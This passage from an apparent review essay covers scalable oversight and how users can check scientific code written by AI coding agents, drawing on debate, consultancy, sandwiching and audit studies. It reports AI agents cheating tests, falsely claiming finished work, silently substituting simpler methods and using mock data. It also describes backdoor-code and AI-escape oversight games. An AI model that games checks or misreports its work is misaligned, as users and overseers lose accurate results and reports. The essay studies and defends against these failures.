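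In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. These judges also did less checking of their own once a critic was involved. For gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts that included an independent check fell from 67–82% under consultancy to 16–31% under debate, where the model tended to summarise the disagreement without working out which side was right.

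Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims. But three pairs met both conditions and two met neither, so the experiment can't separate their effects. More capable models may be better at both criticizing and checking.

In the three successful pairs, the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's, so a judge that just adopted the critic's verdict would have done about as well. That is fine if the critic is honest and competent, as these critics generally were, but the judge hadn't become much of a safeguard against a bad critic.

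### People checking a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues tested whether people could do better than a model that is right three times out of four.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Few were likely to know these subjects. They could question a GPT-3.5 chatbot but could not look anything up. The questions had known answers, and each person got exactly one that the chatbot had answered wrongly when the researchers tested it beforehand.

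The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to the chatbot, but it would have been 75% if they had copied the chatbot's original answers. Of the 192 wrong answers, one for each person, participants got past 72. This overstates how many errors they detected:

- In 20 cases, the chatbot supported the correct answer during the conversation.
- In 12 cases, the participant made a lucky slip, already knew the answer, broke the rules or learned nothing useful.
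- In the other 40, the participant found contradictions in what the chatbot said, worked out the answer from its replies, or did both.

People detected about a fifth of the chatbot's errors by questioning it. Judging by their overall accuracy, they also seem to have given wrong answers to roughly 100 of the 576 questions it had answered correctly, which is more than the number of errors they avoided.

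Half the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers, much like a single-round debate. They were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the others, and the planned test showed no clear benefit. They did do better than the others when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, but Kenton and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with AI judges.

The second study gave people more time and access to outside information. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions in much the same subjects. They saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, which were right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online without AI. Half also got a list from GPT-4 of things to look up.

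The list did not help, as people with it scored 73% and those without it scored 74%. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly worse (72% against 74%). There was no difference among the other 39, who earned $15 for each correct answer and had somewhat different instructions. The list may not have been very good, since experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to be useful.

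Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Alternatively, some questions may have been misleading, and people's searches may have turned up whatever had misled GPT-4.

Ten more people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them beat all 106 people in the main study. We'd expect this pattern if most people adopt the model's answer when they see it, since that would raise weak researchers' scores and lower strong researchers' scores, but ten people are too few to be confident.

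In the second study, internet access gave people much of the information they were missing, but they still scored slightly below the model. They may have lacked the skill to apply what they found to an unfamiliar legal or medical problem. Comparing the two studies is only weak evidence for this, though, because they used different participants and models.

These results conflict with those of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants outperformed the model. On factual questions, the results most likely differ because Bowman's participants knew things the model didn't. The conflict with the debate results is smaller, because the judges in those experiments were AI models. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published study in which an oversight method helped human judges do better than open consultancy with a modern frontier model.

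### How supervision changes as the gap grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied how a supervisor's chances of success change as the model it supervises gets stronger. Language models played four games in which an attacker tried to get something past a guard.

The researchers used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the attacker's rating is d points higher than the guard's, the guard's chance of winning is:

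1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Each model had a general rating, taken from a public site where people compare chatbots, and separate ratings for attacking and guarding in each game. A guard rated equal to its attacker has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower has about a 9% chance. The researchers then fitted lines showing how the attacking and guarding ratings rise with the general rating.

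They used these lines to estimate the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each succeed 80% of the time both succeed only 64% of the time. The estimates below are for a 400-point gap in general rating, with the number of steps that gives the highest chance of success.

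| Game | The guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden culprit in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest win rate, at 51.7%, but a judge who flipped a coin would win half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. The 51.7% is therefore hardly evidence of successful supervision.

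More encouragingly, stronger judges decided more debates correctly, and stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. Recchia and colleagues object that the questions stayed equally difficult throughout, so stronger judges may have already known more of the answers without being any better at evaluating arguments.

In Backdoor Code, the attacker altered a Python program so that it still passed its original tests but gave a wrong output for one input the attacker chose. The guard then read the code with the comments removed. General ability helped attackers more than guards. Stronger attackers were more likely to produce a working fault, but they were no better at hiding one.

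The 10% figure is also an extrapolation. In the games that the models played, even the strongest attackers won barely more than half the time against the weakest guards. Engels and colleagues say that many of the hidden faults would be obvious to a person, which suggests that their attackers were unrealistically easy to catch. They also say that real attacks can be spread across several files, which suggests that the guards' job was unrealistically easy too.

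### Non-experts who direct coding agents

Most of these methods help someone judge finished work, but Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, try to help non-experts explain what they want before a coding agent starts. The user begins with a short request, such as asking for a recipe-sharing website. An AI system divides the project into small topics and asks multiple-choice or ranking questions about each one. The user can also answer "don't know" or "don't care". The system uses each answer to revise the remaining questions, then writes a detailed requirements document.

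To test this, Zhou and colleagues used AI to write requirements documents for 37 cases based on real websites, and treated these documents as the truth about what each user wanted. Another AI model, which could see the original document, played a non-expert user. A third model judged what share of the original requirements appeared in the new document.

| Model writing the document | Coding agent, no conversation | Ordinary conversation | Structured questions |
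|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The paper's headline improvement of 54% is Gemini's relative gain over ordinary conversation, which gave the weakest result in the table. The gain over Google's coding agent is 19%. For Claude, the structured questions added only two percentage points to what its coding agent achieved without conversation.

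Websites that a coding agent built from the better documents also met more of the requirements, 65.6% compared with 33.8%, according to an AI judge.

There is much less evidence from real people. One hired non-expert used the system on ten cases, and the documents came closer to the intended requirements as the person answered more questions. An AI model playing a non-expert may answer more patiently and consistently than a person would. It is also given a complete description of the intended requirements, which many real users don't have.

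Here the user, who supervises the model, knows what they want and the model doesn't. The model asks questions to get that information, but answering them doesn't teach the user to judge code. Zhou and colleagues leave most of the supervision of code to future work, so even a user with a perfect requirements document would need some way to tell whether the program follows it.

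## Do users of scientific code resemble those supervisors?

The oversight experiments stem from a larger worry that companies may train future models on the approval of people who can't judge the work, and that those models may have reasons to mislead those people. A researcher who gets a heat-flow program from a coding agent is partly in this situation, and how much depends on what the researcher knows.

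### Is the agent more able than the user?

*SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight coding agents on 119 tasks from 98 scientific software projects, in fields from chemistry to astronomy. Most of the tasks are repairs. In one, the agent has to reconcile two descriptions of the same crystal without changing its energy. The agents could run some visible tests as they worked. A solution counted as right if it then passed hidden tests with other inputs and boundary conditions.

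The best agent, Claude Code running Opus 5, scored 96.6% on the visible tests but passed all the hidden tests on 47.9% of the tasks. An agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro passed every visible test on all 119 tasks but failed at least one hidden test on 69 of them. Someone who had only the visible tests could not have used them to tell those 69 faulty solutions from the 50 that passed every hidden test.

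Xu and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. Of Opus 5's 62 failures, 24 came from a wrong or incomplete scientific idea. In another 21, the agent fixed one part of the program but not the parts that had to work with it. In 11, the fix worked only for the case the agent had seen, and in two the agent treated only the visible symptom. The remaining four were technical failures. A scientist who knew the subject might have caught many of the 24, but catching the 21 requires knowledge of the software.

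These scores compare agents with each other, not with scientists, and Opus 5 is no longer the best model. Another benchmark shows roughly how fast agents have improved. In August 2026, Terminal-Bench, a project that builds tests for AI agents, released 70 tasks drawn from researchers' own work, and Opus 5 scored highest, at 30%. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page lists GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at 68.1%. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached 74.6% in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

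Some of that rise may come from how the tasks were chosen. Reviewers rejected tasks that the leading models of the time solved easily, which lowered those models' scores. But the best score more than doubled in about three months, so "under half" is probably a poor guide to what agents can do now.

Models' abilities are also uneven. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models solved two open problems in black hole physics before their release. In the same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI met the group's standard for its own employees.

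So the agent is probably better than most of its users at writing and running code, and often worse than a good scientist at deciding what the code should compute. Its users therefore only partly resemble the supervisors in the oversight problem. In many of the substitutions described so far, though, the agent used something simpler because it couldn't get the requested method to work. A user who can't tell success from failure needs help whether the agent is more capable than they are or just unreliable.

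### What does the user lack?

Users rarely have information withheld from them, unlike some judges in the debate experiments, who could not see the passage they were asked about. The researcher with the rod has the program and usually the run record, and although the correct temperatures are missing, nobody is withholding them.

Users of scientific code are often short of time. The projects that Xu and colleagues used average about 80,600 lines of code. Someone who reads 200 lines an hour would need about 400 hours, or ten working weeks, to read one. The reference solutions add 118 lines and delete 45 on average, so a person could read one in an hour, but whether it is right may still depend on the rest of the project's code.

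Many users also lack skill. OpenAI's introduction to the projects collected by Li and colleagues describes research tools that began as code for a single paper, written by small teams with limited engineering experience and little time for testing. Because those teams lacked both skill and time, it can be hard to tell which caused them to miss a fault.

One way to separate them is to imagine giving the user a free month. A numerical analyst would read the rod program and find backward Euler on the first day. A physicist who had never studied time-stepping schemes could reread the code all month without recognising the method, unless they spent part of the month learning numerical methods. The analyst fits the 2016 definition of scalable oversight, in which people are able to judge but can't judge everything. The physicist is closer to the 2022 definition, although people can learn the skill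 the physicist lacks, which may not be true of skills that no human has.

### Does anyone know the right answer?

The researcher has to check whether the program's temperatures are right and whether it uses Crank–Nicolson. Perhaps nobody knows the rod's true temperatures, but any competent numerical analyst can settle the second question by examining the code.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute call a task crisp if it has clear criteria and experts reliably agree on the answer, and fuzzy otherwise. Their examples of crisp tasks include writing code for an experiment. By that standard, spotting method substitution is usually a crisp task, even though some people find it hard.

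The decisions around the code can be fuzzier. Experts could disagree about whether backward Euler is accurate enough for the purpose, or whether a model of the rod can ignore heat lost to the air. Bowkis and colleagues add that work that looks crisp can contain many small judgement calls. The agent's choice of the simpler blurring calculation in CLAX-PT was one such judgement call.

A user judging the method, then, resembles a participant in a sandwiching experiment, because an expert somewhere could grade their verdict. But when they judge the result itself, they may be closer to the situation that sandwiching is meant to imitate, in which no expert could grade it.

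### What survives the user's approval

Bowkis and colleagues discuss a plan to have AI agents do alignment research, which aims to ensure that future AI systems have safe aims. This research includes many fuzzy tasks on which people's judgement is systematically flawed. If a company trains agents on that judgement, the agents learn to produce what people accept, so acceptance is no longer good evidence that the work is correct. The remaining errors tend to be the ones that reviewers are least likely to catch.

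They expect other features of AI work to make this worse. Agents may make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no human would make them. Agents also produce more than reviewers can read, and copies of one model tend to share faults. These problems can arise even when no agent is trying to sabotage the research.

The core of this argument carries over to scientific code, but it helps to separate filtering from training. Suppose an agent writes 100 programs, 30 of them faulty, and the user spots the fault in 20 and sends those back. If the agent repairs all 20 properly, the error rate falls from 30% to 10%, but the user can't see any of the remaining faults. If a quarter of the repairs merely hide the symptom, as the constant α did in CLAX-PT, 15 faulty programs are left and all of them look fine.

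Users approve work based on what they can see, so the faults in approved work are mostly ones they can't see. This filtering happens with human programmers too, and it needs no training. It is the strongest reason to think the two situations are alike.

Unlike filtering, training can change the mix of faults before the user sees any code. A model rewarded for approval can earn more reward by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes that are harder to notice. In the experiment with student programmers, Wen and colleagues found mostly the second.

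A scientist decides whether to use a program in a paper, but that decision doesn't itself change the model that wrote the program. A company could later train on records of what its users accepted and rejected. It is unclear how much companies do this with coding agents, and one scientist's choices would hardly matter even if they did.

On this condition, the typical user is not the supervisor that oversight researchers have in mind. But the agent was trained before the user first opened it. If the people and automated tests that scored its work missed numerical shortcuts, the agent may have learned that shortcuts are acceptable, and the user bears the consequences of that weak supervision.

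### Does the agent have a reason to mislead?

In some oversight studies, experimenters tell the AI to defend a wrong answer, but nobody tells a coding agent to defend the wrong temperature curve. Nguyen's agent also told the truth about α when asked.

An agent may still have learned that finished work earns more reward than unfinished work. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own reports on two models from early 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed the task in 29% of samples.

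A scientist can set an impossible task by accident, for example by asking for a solver from a library that the computer doesn't have and can't download. The agent can then say that it can't do what was asked, or it can hand over something else. The two models have since been replaced, and the figures don't measure how often their successors would do the same in ordinary scientific work.

The incentive is therefore weaker and narrower than the one oversight researchers fear most. It is an incentive to make work look finished, and there is little sign that agents aim to mislead scientists about heat or galaxies. But a summary that wrongly reports the work as finished can do its reader the same damage.

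### What scientists can do that judges usually can't

Unlike the judges in most oversight experiments, a scientist can rerun the program with half the step size, a different starting temperature or another operating system, and can come back to it for months.

A scientist may also know things that the agent doesn't, but passing that knowledge on helps less than one might expect. Xu and colleagues ran two agents on 91 of their tasks, with and without extra scientific guidance such as equations, expected properties and expert diagnoses. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 29 tasks with the guidance and 33 without it, while DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 21 with it and 15 without. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. In some of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, the agent seems to have relied too early on the explanation it was given.

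Later experiments are a stronger check. The researcher can heat a real rod and measure its temperature, and the readings don't depend on anyone's knowledge of numerical methods.

But the measurements test the whole calculation at once, so an error in a fitted parameter can hide an error in the method. In the simplified rod, the temperature difference decays at a rate proportional to the conductivity. Suppose the researcher doesn't know the conductivity and adjusts it until the program agrees with the measurements. With the ten backward Euler steps used earlier, the program matches the true curve exactly at every step when the conductivity is 5.2% too high. The researcher sees no disagreement with experiment and publishes that value.

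Rerunning the program with time steps half as long would expose the fault. The best-fitting conductivity is then only 2.5% too high, and a property of the metal shouldn't depend on the length of a time step. So the scientist has the means to find the fault, but needs to know to try changing the step length.

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger draws a more general lesson for scalable oversight from the history of science, in which societies have repeatedly discovered truths that nobody knew or could verify at the start. Hubinger gives much of the credit to experiments, in which ideas succeed by predicting the results, and to people who work on a problem in good faith for a long time and share what they find. He gives peer review less credit, because researchers in some fields sought reviewers' approval and gradually began choosing whichever analysis gave a publishable p-value.

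Bowkis and colleagues agree that repeated attempts correct most errors in most fields. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, but gave it up after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Bowkis and colleagues argue that correction can't be relied on in alignment, because a system wrongly judged safe could be released before anyone finds the mistake.

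Errors in most scientific code have limited consequences. A wrong conductivity value confuses the literature and perhaps leads to a retraction. This is a difference from the oversight problem, and probably the best argument against the comparison.

This argument is about science as a whole, but a user has to decide this week whether to trust a plot. The faulty chemistry script circulated for five years before anyone reported the problem. Correction also depends on different groups making independent mistakes. If three laboratories each have a 10% chance of a wrong result, all three will be wrong once in 1,000 times if their errors are independent, but once in ten times if the error comes from a shortcut that all their agents share. In the second case, their agreement will look like confirmation.

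### Three kinds of user

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines verifiability as how often a user's verdict on an agent's output is correct. This depends on both the user and the agent, so the same program can be easy for one person to verify and impossible for another. A high score can be misleading, because a user who accepts every output will get one whenever the agent is usually right.

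Here is roughly what three users could do with the rod program.

| | Expert in the method | Subject expert without numerics | Novice in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise backward Euler in the code | Yes, given time | Probably not | No |
| Know that halving the time step should quarter the error | Yes | Only if someone tells them | No |
| Notice a missing term in the heat equation | Perhaps | Yes, if the equation is written out | No |
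| Judge whether an error of two percentage points matters | Perhaps | Yes | No |

An expert in the method is a weak supervisor only when there is too much code to read. More time, or a tool that pointed to the 50 lines that matter, would solve most of the problem.

Novices seem at first to be the best match for those supervisors, because they are the least likely to notice errors. Wang and colleagues write that experienced programmers prefer to inspect the details of code, while novices may rely on plain-language explanations and visible results. They also cite a survey in which less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains from AI and the most trouble reviewing its output.

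But someone who has never heard of Crank–Nicolson is unlikely to ask for it, and if the user names no method, there is no requested method to replace with another. A student might still copy the name from a paper or an adviser's email. The non-experts in a sandwiching experiment are also supposed to understand the task and lack only part of what it requires, whereas a complete novice may not be able to say what a good answer would look like.

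The subject expert who doesn't know numerics most closely resembles the weak supervisor. They know what the program is for and ask for a method by name, perhaps because other papers in the field use it. They can judge everything about the curve except whether the named method produced it, and a numerical analyst could check their verdict. They may also be easier to mislead than the novice in one way, because the curve matches the physics they know, and that match can feel like a check on the method.

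Few people stay in one column, and an agent that works across a whole project will eventually give any of them something they are poorly equipped to judge.

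## Does reading the code and the run record find what output tests miss?

Crank–Nicolson and backward Euler can share nearly all their code. In the simplified rod, a program can advance the temperatures u by a time step h by solving

(1 + θhA) u_new = (1 − (1 − θ)hA) u_old

where A describes how heat flows between neighbouring points and θ is a number between 0 and 1. Setting θ to 0.5 gives Crank–Nicolson, and setting it to 1 gives backward Euler. In the output, the difference is a curve that ends about two percentage points too high. In the code, it is one number that anyone who knows the formula can read.

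Reading the code can also reveal that one algorithm was swapped for another that gives the same output. A program that tries every assignment of workers to jobs gives the same total cost as the Hungarian algorithm, but its code contains a loop over all the assignments.

Sometimes the code alone doesn't show which solver produced a plot, because a project may contain both solvers and choose between them in a settings file, or the agent may have edited the program after making the plot. The run record can then show which version ran, and perhaps why. It might contain a failed attempt at Crank–Nicolson, an error message and an edit that changed θ from 0.5 to 1. Names and comments are weaker evidence, because a function called "crank_nicolson" will still run with θ = 1.

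The evidence can be obvious in the code, as it was in a submission to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research by AI agents. The submission was about finding new catalysts and included checks by density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical way to calculate a material's energy. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025), written by Claude Code, found that the program drew these energies at random between −0.8 and −0.2. It also drew each material's distance from stability at random, which would make about a quarter of all candidates perfectly stable, whatever they contained. No single value looks wrong, but anyone reading the code can see the random number generator, under a comment labeling the results "mock".

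### The paper alone, or the code and logs too

To measure how much this evidence helps, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two AI systems that plan experiments, run them and write papers about them. An AI classifier looked for four faults in the systems' work:

- testing on conveniently easy datasets
- letting test data leak into training
- misusing a metric, for example by replacing the one requested
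- trying several approaches and reporting whichever did best on the test data.

For each fault, the researchers assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. The classifier judged each project from its paper alone and then from its paper, logs and code.

| Fault | Paper alone: caught / false alarms | With logs and code: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets | 67% / 52% | 87% / 42% |
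| Leaked test data | 47% / 56% | 83% / 22% |
| Misused metric | 42% / 44% | 76% / 29% |
| Selective reporting | 32% / 25% | 67% / 27% |
| Overall | 47.0% / 44.3% | 78.3% / 30.0% |

With only the paper, the classifier flagged sound projects almost as often as faulty ones, so it was close to guessing. Its miss rate fell from 53% to about 22% when it had the logs and code.

The improvement may be smaller in practice. Some faults rarely or never occurred naturally, so the researchers planted them by editing the code and changing the logs to match. These planted faults always left evidence in the code and logs, but may have left none in the paper. The classifier received the logs and code together, so the overall figures don't separate what each contributed.

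Luo and colleagues also found silent changes they had not planted. In one experiment, they deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test data, so a program that used the data as given should score no more than about 80% or 70%. In 7 of 40 runs, a system used only part of the data or made up its own. Some of these runs scored 100%, and several of the resulting papers didn't mention the change. The researchers knew that 100% was impossible because they had mislabelled the data, but an ordinary user would have seen an excellent score and would have had to look in the code to learn which data the program had loaded.

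People also find many problems when they have this evidence. In *FARS* (2026), human reviewers checked an automated research system's papers against code, logs and raw outputs. Of 282 reviews, 124 described at least one integrity failure, such as a method that didn't match the code or a number that nobody could trace. Only 16.7% of all the reviews recorded a formal violation, so reviewers often noticed a problem but treated it as minor. These counts don't show how many problems the reviewers missed.

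### Comparing code with a described method

In *SCICOQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) tested whether language models could find places where a project's code departs from the paper describing it. This is the closest test of finding a substituted method, with the paper in place of the user's request. They excluded ordinary bugs and counted a mismatch only if it changed the science, for example by using a different kind of normalisation from the one in the paper.

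The researchers gathered 92 real mismatches between papers and their code from problem reports on GitHub and published attempts to reproduce papers. They also had GPT-5 plant 543 more in projects from several sciences. Each of 22 models received a paper and its code and listed the mismatches it found. The two best, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real ones. GPT-5 found 70.0% of the planted ones, but it had planted them itself.

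Most of the mismatches the models flagged were real. Baumgärtner and Gurevych compiled 129 mismatches from 20 papers by combining those already in their dataset with others that models had found and a person had confirmed. GPT-5 found 66 of these and made 9 false reports, while Gemini 2.5 Pro found 53 and made 3. The 129 don't include mismatches that nobody noticed, so the true miss rates could be higher. Because the study only used papers with known mismatches, it doesn't show how often a model would raise a false alarm about a sound project.

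The models were best at noticing that the code lacked a step described in the paper and worst at noticing that it did something the paper never mentioned. A missing Crank–Nicolson step would therefore be easier for them to catch than an unexplained constant like the α in CLAX-PT.

Performance also fell as the paper and code got longer. When the researchers withheld the paper, the leading models found only about half as many real mismatches, so a reviewer needs the request as well as the code. Even with both the paper and the code, the best models in this test missed more than half of the real mismatches, though newer models may well do better.

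Finding a mismatch doesn't show who caused it. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 48 social-science papers whose results people had already reproduced. The agents got the data and a summary of each paper's methods, but not its code or results. The best agent's estimates had the same sign as the originals 91% of the time, and more than 80% were within 1.96 standard errors of the originals.

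Where the numbers differed, another agent compared the new code with the original and traced each divergence to a source:

- the paper had omitted or misdescribed something in its own code
- the summary had lost or distorted something in the paper
- the agent had not followed the summary
- some of the data were missing.

The papers accounted for the largest share, and agents' errors came second. One paper reported an F-statistic, which summarises the strength of a statistical relationship, without specifying the version. One agent used a software library's default version and got a different number. This was not method substitution, because the paper had not specified which version to use.

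People who audited a sample confirmed 49 of 53 divergences. Of 49 explanations of the cause, they confirmed only 33, were unsure about ten and rejected six. Comparing two programs side by side seems to be a reliable way to find differences but a much less reliable way to explain them. The search also started from numbers that disagreed, so it would not have examined a different method that happened to give matching results.

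### How often reviewers reject sound code

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured an AI auditor's misses and false alarms on code written for SciCode, a benchmark that divides research problems into steps, each with numerical tests written by scientists. The auditor read 81 pieces of code that failed these tests and 150 that passed. It saw a description of the task but not the tests, and it came from a different company than the model that wrote the code.

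| What the auditor received | Faulty code flagged | Correct code flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Task described as one step, one reading | 61.7% | 19.8% |
| Task described as one step, eight readings | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| Task described as the whole problem, eight readings | 87.7% | 68.7% |

Code counted as flagged if the auditor objected to it in any reading, so extra readings caught more faults but also flagged more correct code. The task description mattered even more. When it covered the whole problem, the auditor sometimes flagged a single step for not solving all of it. Using that description gave the lowest miss rate in the table, but a user would have to investigate two thirds of the correct code.

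These faults show up as wrong outputs, so the rates may not apply to code that substitutes a different method. Some of the labels are also doubtful. Dong cites an expert review of SciCode that found contradictory instructions and tests that reject correct solutions.

### From reading code to writing checks

An AI reviewer can also turn its reading into tests that a user can run. In *SPECGUARDBENCH*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 291 tasks from 13 Python projects. For each task, an agent received a written requirement, the project's code and one implementation of the requirement. It then wrote checks and inputs to run them on.

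The researchers ran the agent's checks on several programs:

- a correct one
- one that broke the requirement in a way the project's existing tests missed
- one or more that differed from the correct program but still met the requirement.

| Agent | Missed the violation | Rejected sound code | Right about every program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6-sol | 18.2% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 34.7% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
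| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33.3% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 25.8% | 15.1% | 62.9% |

The false alarms came from checks that were stricter than the requirement. For the rod, an equivalent mistake would be requiring a program to match one Crank–Nicolson program's temperatures to the last digit, which would reject other correct Crank–Nicolson programs.

Faulty checks also caused many of the missed violations. For Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about three quarters of the misses remained even after Zhong and colleagues supplied inputs known to expose the violation. Running more tests would not have helped much in those cases, because the checks tested for the wrong thing.

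### Three layers of verification

The auditing framework that Yu and colleagues used in their 30 reproductions combines a check on results with checks on the code and logs, in three layers:

1. **Numerical.** The method must beat or lose to its comparison method as it did in the original paper, and its score must be within a set tolerance of the original score.
2. **Semantic.** An automated reviewer compares the code and logs with the run's written contract and looks for shortcuts, such as a score typed directly into the program.
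3. **Structural.** A program analyses the code, confirms that the required components are present, and compares the pattern of function calls with a reference version.

Suppose the original paper reported 80 for its method and 75 for the comparison. With a tolerance of 2%, a reproduction that gets 79 and 76 passes the numerical layer, and so does a program that only prints those numbers. The structural layer should detect that the second program contains no model. It would probably miss backward Euler in the rod program, because changing θ from 0.5 to 1 leaves every function call in place. With a tolerance of 5%, the numerical layer would also accept the backward Euler result, so only the semantic layer could catch the change.

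Yu and colleagues removed each layer in turn from the complete system, which had an average overall score of 44.2. The score fell by 0.7 points without the numerical layer, 1.6 without the structural layer and 5.5 without the semantic layer. Removing the semantic layer also made the results vary much more. Yu and colleagues conclude that semantic checking does the most to contain shortcuts. That fits the other evidence that plausible numbers are a weak safeguard, but the scores don't measure how many shortcuts each layer caught.

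The composite score in their main comparison gives 20% of the weight to code design, 25% to reliability, 25% to rigour and 30% to completeness. A fall of about 18 points in completeness alone would therefore lower the composite by 5.5, even if no more substitutions got through. A layer that correctly stopped a run for using the wrong method could also lower the score by leaving the work unfinished. The complete system scored 58.8 in the main comparison, so the 44.2 may come from a different formula, but any average that includes completeness could fall for the same reasons.

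Removing one layer at a time can also hide what overlapping layers do. If the semantic and structural layers catch the same ten substitutions, removing either layer lets none through. The ablation is reasonable evidence that the semantic layer improves the finished work, but to measure each layer's miss and false-alarm rates, researchers would have to mix known substitutions with sound runs and count what each layer flagged.

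### What the agent's own report is worth

Users who read neither the code nor the record depend on the agent's summary. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined real conversations in which a developer challenged an agent's claim and the agent admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 claims they classified, 69.3% overstated success. The others misreported what had happened, credited work to the wrong place or version, or gave faulty technical explanations.

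Those percentages cover only false claims that users noticed and agents admitted, so they don't measure how common false claims are. The researchers estimated that from a separate random sample of 435 reports and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of them.

The agents that made false claims had often done real work. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the user didn't have what they had asked for.

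The record can expose many of these claims. Yang and colleagues built a detector that takes each claim in a report and looks for evidence in the record up to that point. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims and flagged 2.2% of the faithful ones. The same underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, caught 59.7% and flagged 4.2% of the faithful ones when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. One claim that only the detector caught closely resembles a substitution. The agent reported a list with "infinite scroll", but the code had a "Load more" button.

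These rates are far better than those for mismatches between papers and code. The model is newer, and the task is easier because the reviewer starts with a particular claim instead of searching a whole project for an unknown problem. The comparison also left out claims that the record couldn't settle.

A silent substitution may not involve a false claim. "I solved the heat equation and saved the plot" is true even if the agent substituted backward Euler for the requested method, so a detector that checks claims one by one would have nothing to flag. If the user asks the agent to state its time-stepping method and the line that implements it, there would at least be a claim to check.

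When an automated system writes a paper, it is also reporting on its own work. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an audit that checked whether the method described in each paper matched the code. It did in 5 of 15 papers by Sakana's AI Scientist v2 and 12 of 15 by another system, AI-Researcher. ScientistOne itself matched in 14 of 15, though its developers ran the audit.

The run record can be wrong too. The software that connects a model to its tools usually writes the record, and *Hearsay* (2026) tested what happens when this software reports a failed test as passed. The false message appeared in 11 of 14 runs. A separate log, kept outside that software, contained each program's exit code, a number that shows whether the program succeeded. Checking this log revealed all 11 false messages and raised no false alarms in 14 normal runs.

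Agreement between the record and the report is also limited evidence that a result is correct. Dong created reports with planted errors and ran a program that traced each reported number to its source. The program caught all 49 reports that disagreed with the results file or log, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared everywhere. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, 21 of them for a sound reason, usually by working out the result from the code. In one case, the report gave 1,000 where the code would produce 1. But these calculations were short, and no reviewer could work through a large fluid simulation in the same way.

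### Reviewers who share the author's errors

An agent that reads another agent's code may accept the mistakes in it. Zhong and colleagues tested this by repeating 100 of their tasks with the faulty implementation as the example. Although they had told the agents to follow the written requirement, not the code, the share of tasks on which an agent's checks judged every program correctly fell by 19 to 31 percentage points.

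The agents failed in different ways. Opus 5 caught 66% of the violations when it saw correct code, but only 33% when it saw the faulty code. When its checks rejected the faulty code, it usually decided the checks were wrong. GPT-5.6-sol's catch rate fell only from 83% to 78%, but the share of tasks on which its checks rejected the correct implementation rose from 4% to 29%. An agent that reads a backward Euler program before writing tests for it could make either mistake.

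Having a model from another company audit the code may help. In Dong's experiment on single steps of scientific code, such an auditor flagged 72.8% of the faulty pieces after eight readings, while the model that had written them flagged about 26%. The model that wrote the code also flagged less of the correct code (18.0% compared with 36.0%), so part of the gap comes from its flagging less code overall. The two auditors differed in ability and settings too, so the gap doesn't measure a model's bias towards its own work. Different models can still make the same mistake, as independently written programs do.

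### When the test harness is wrong

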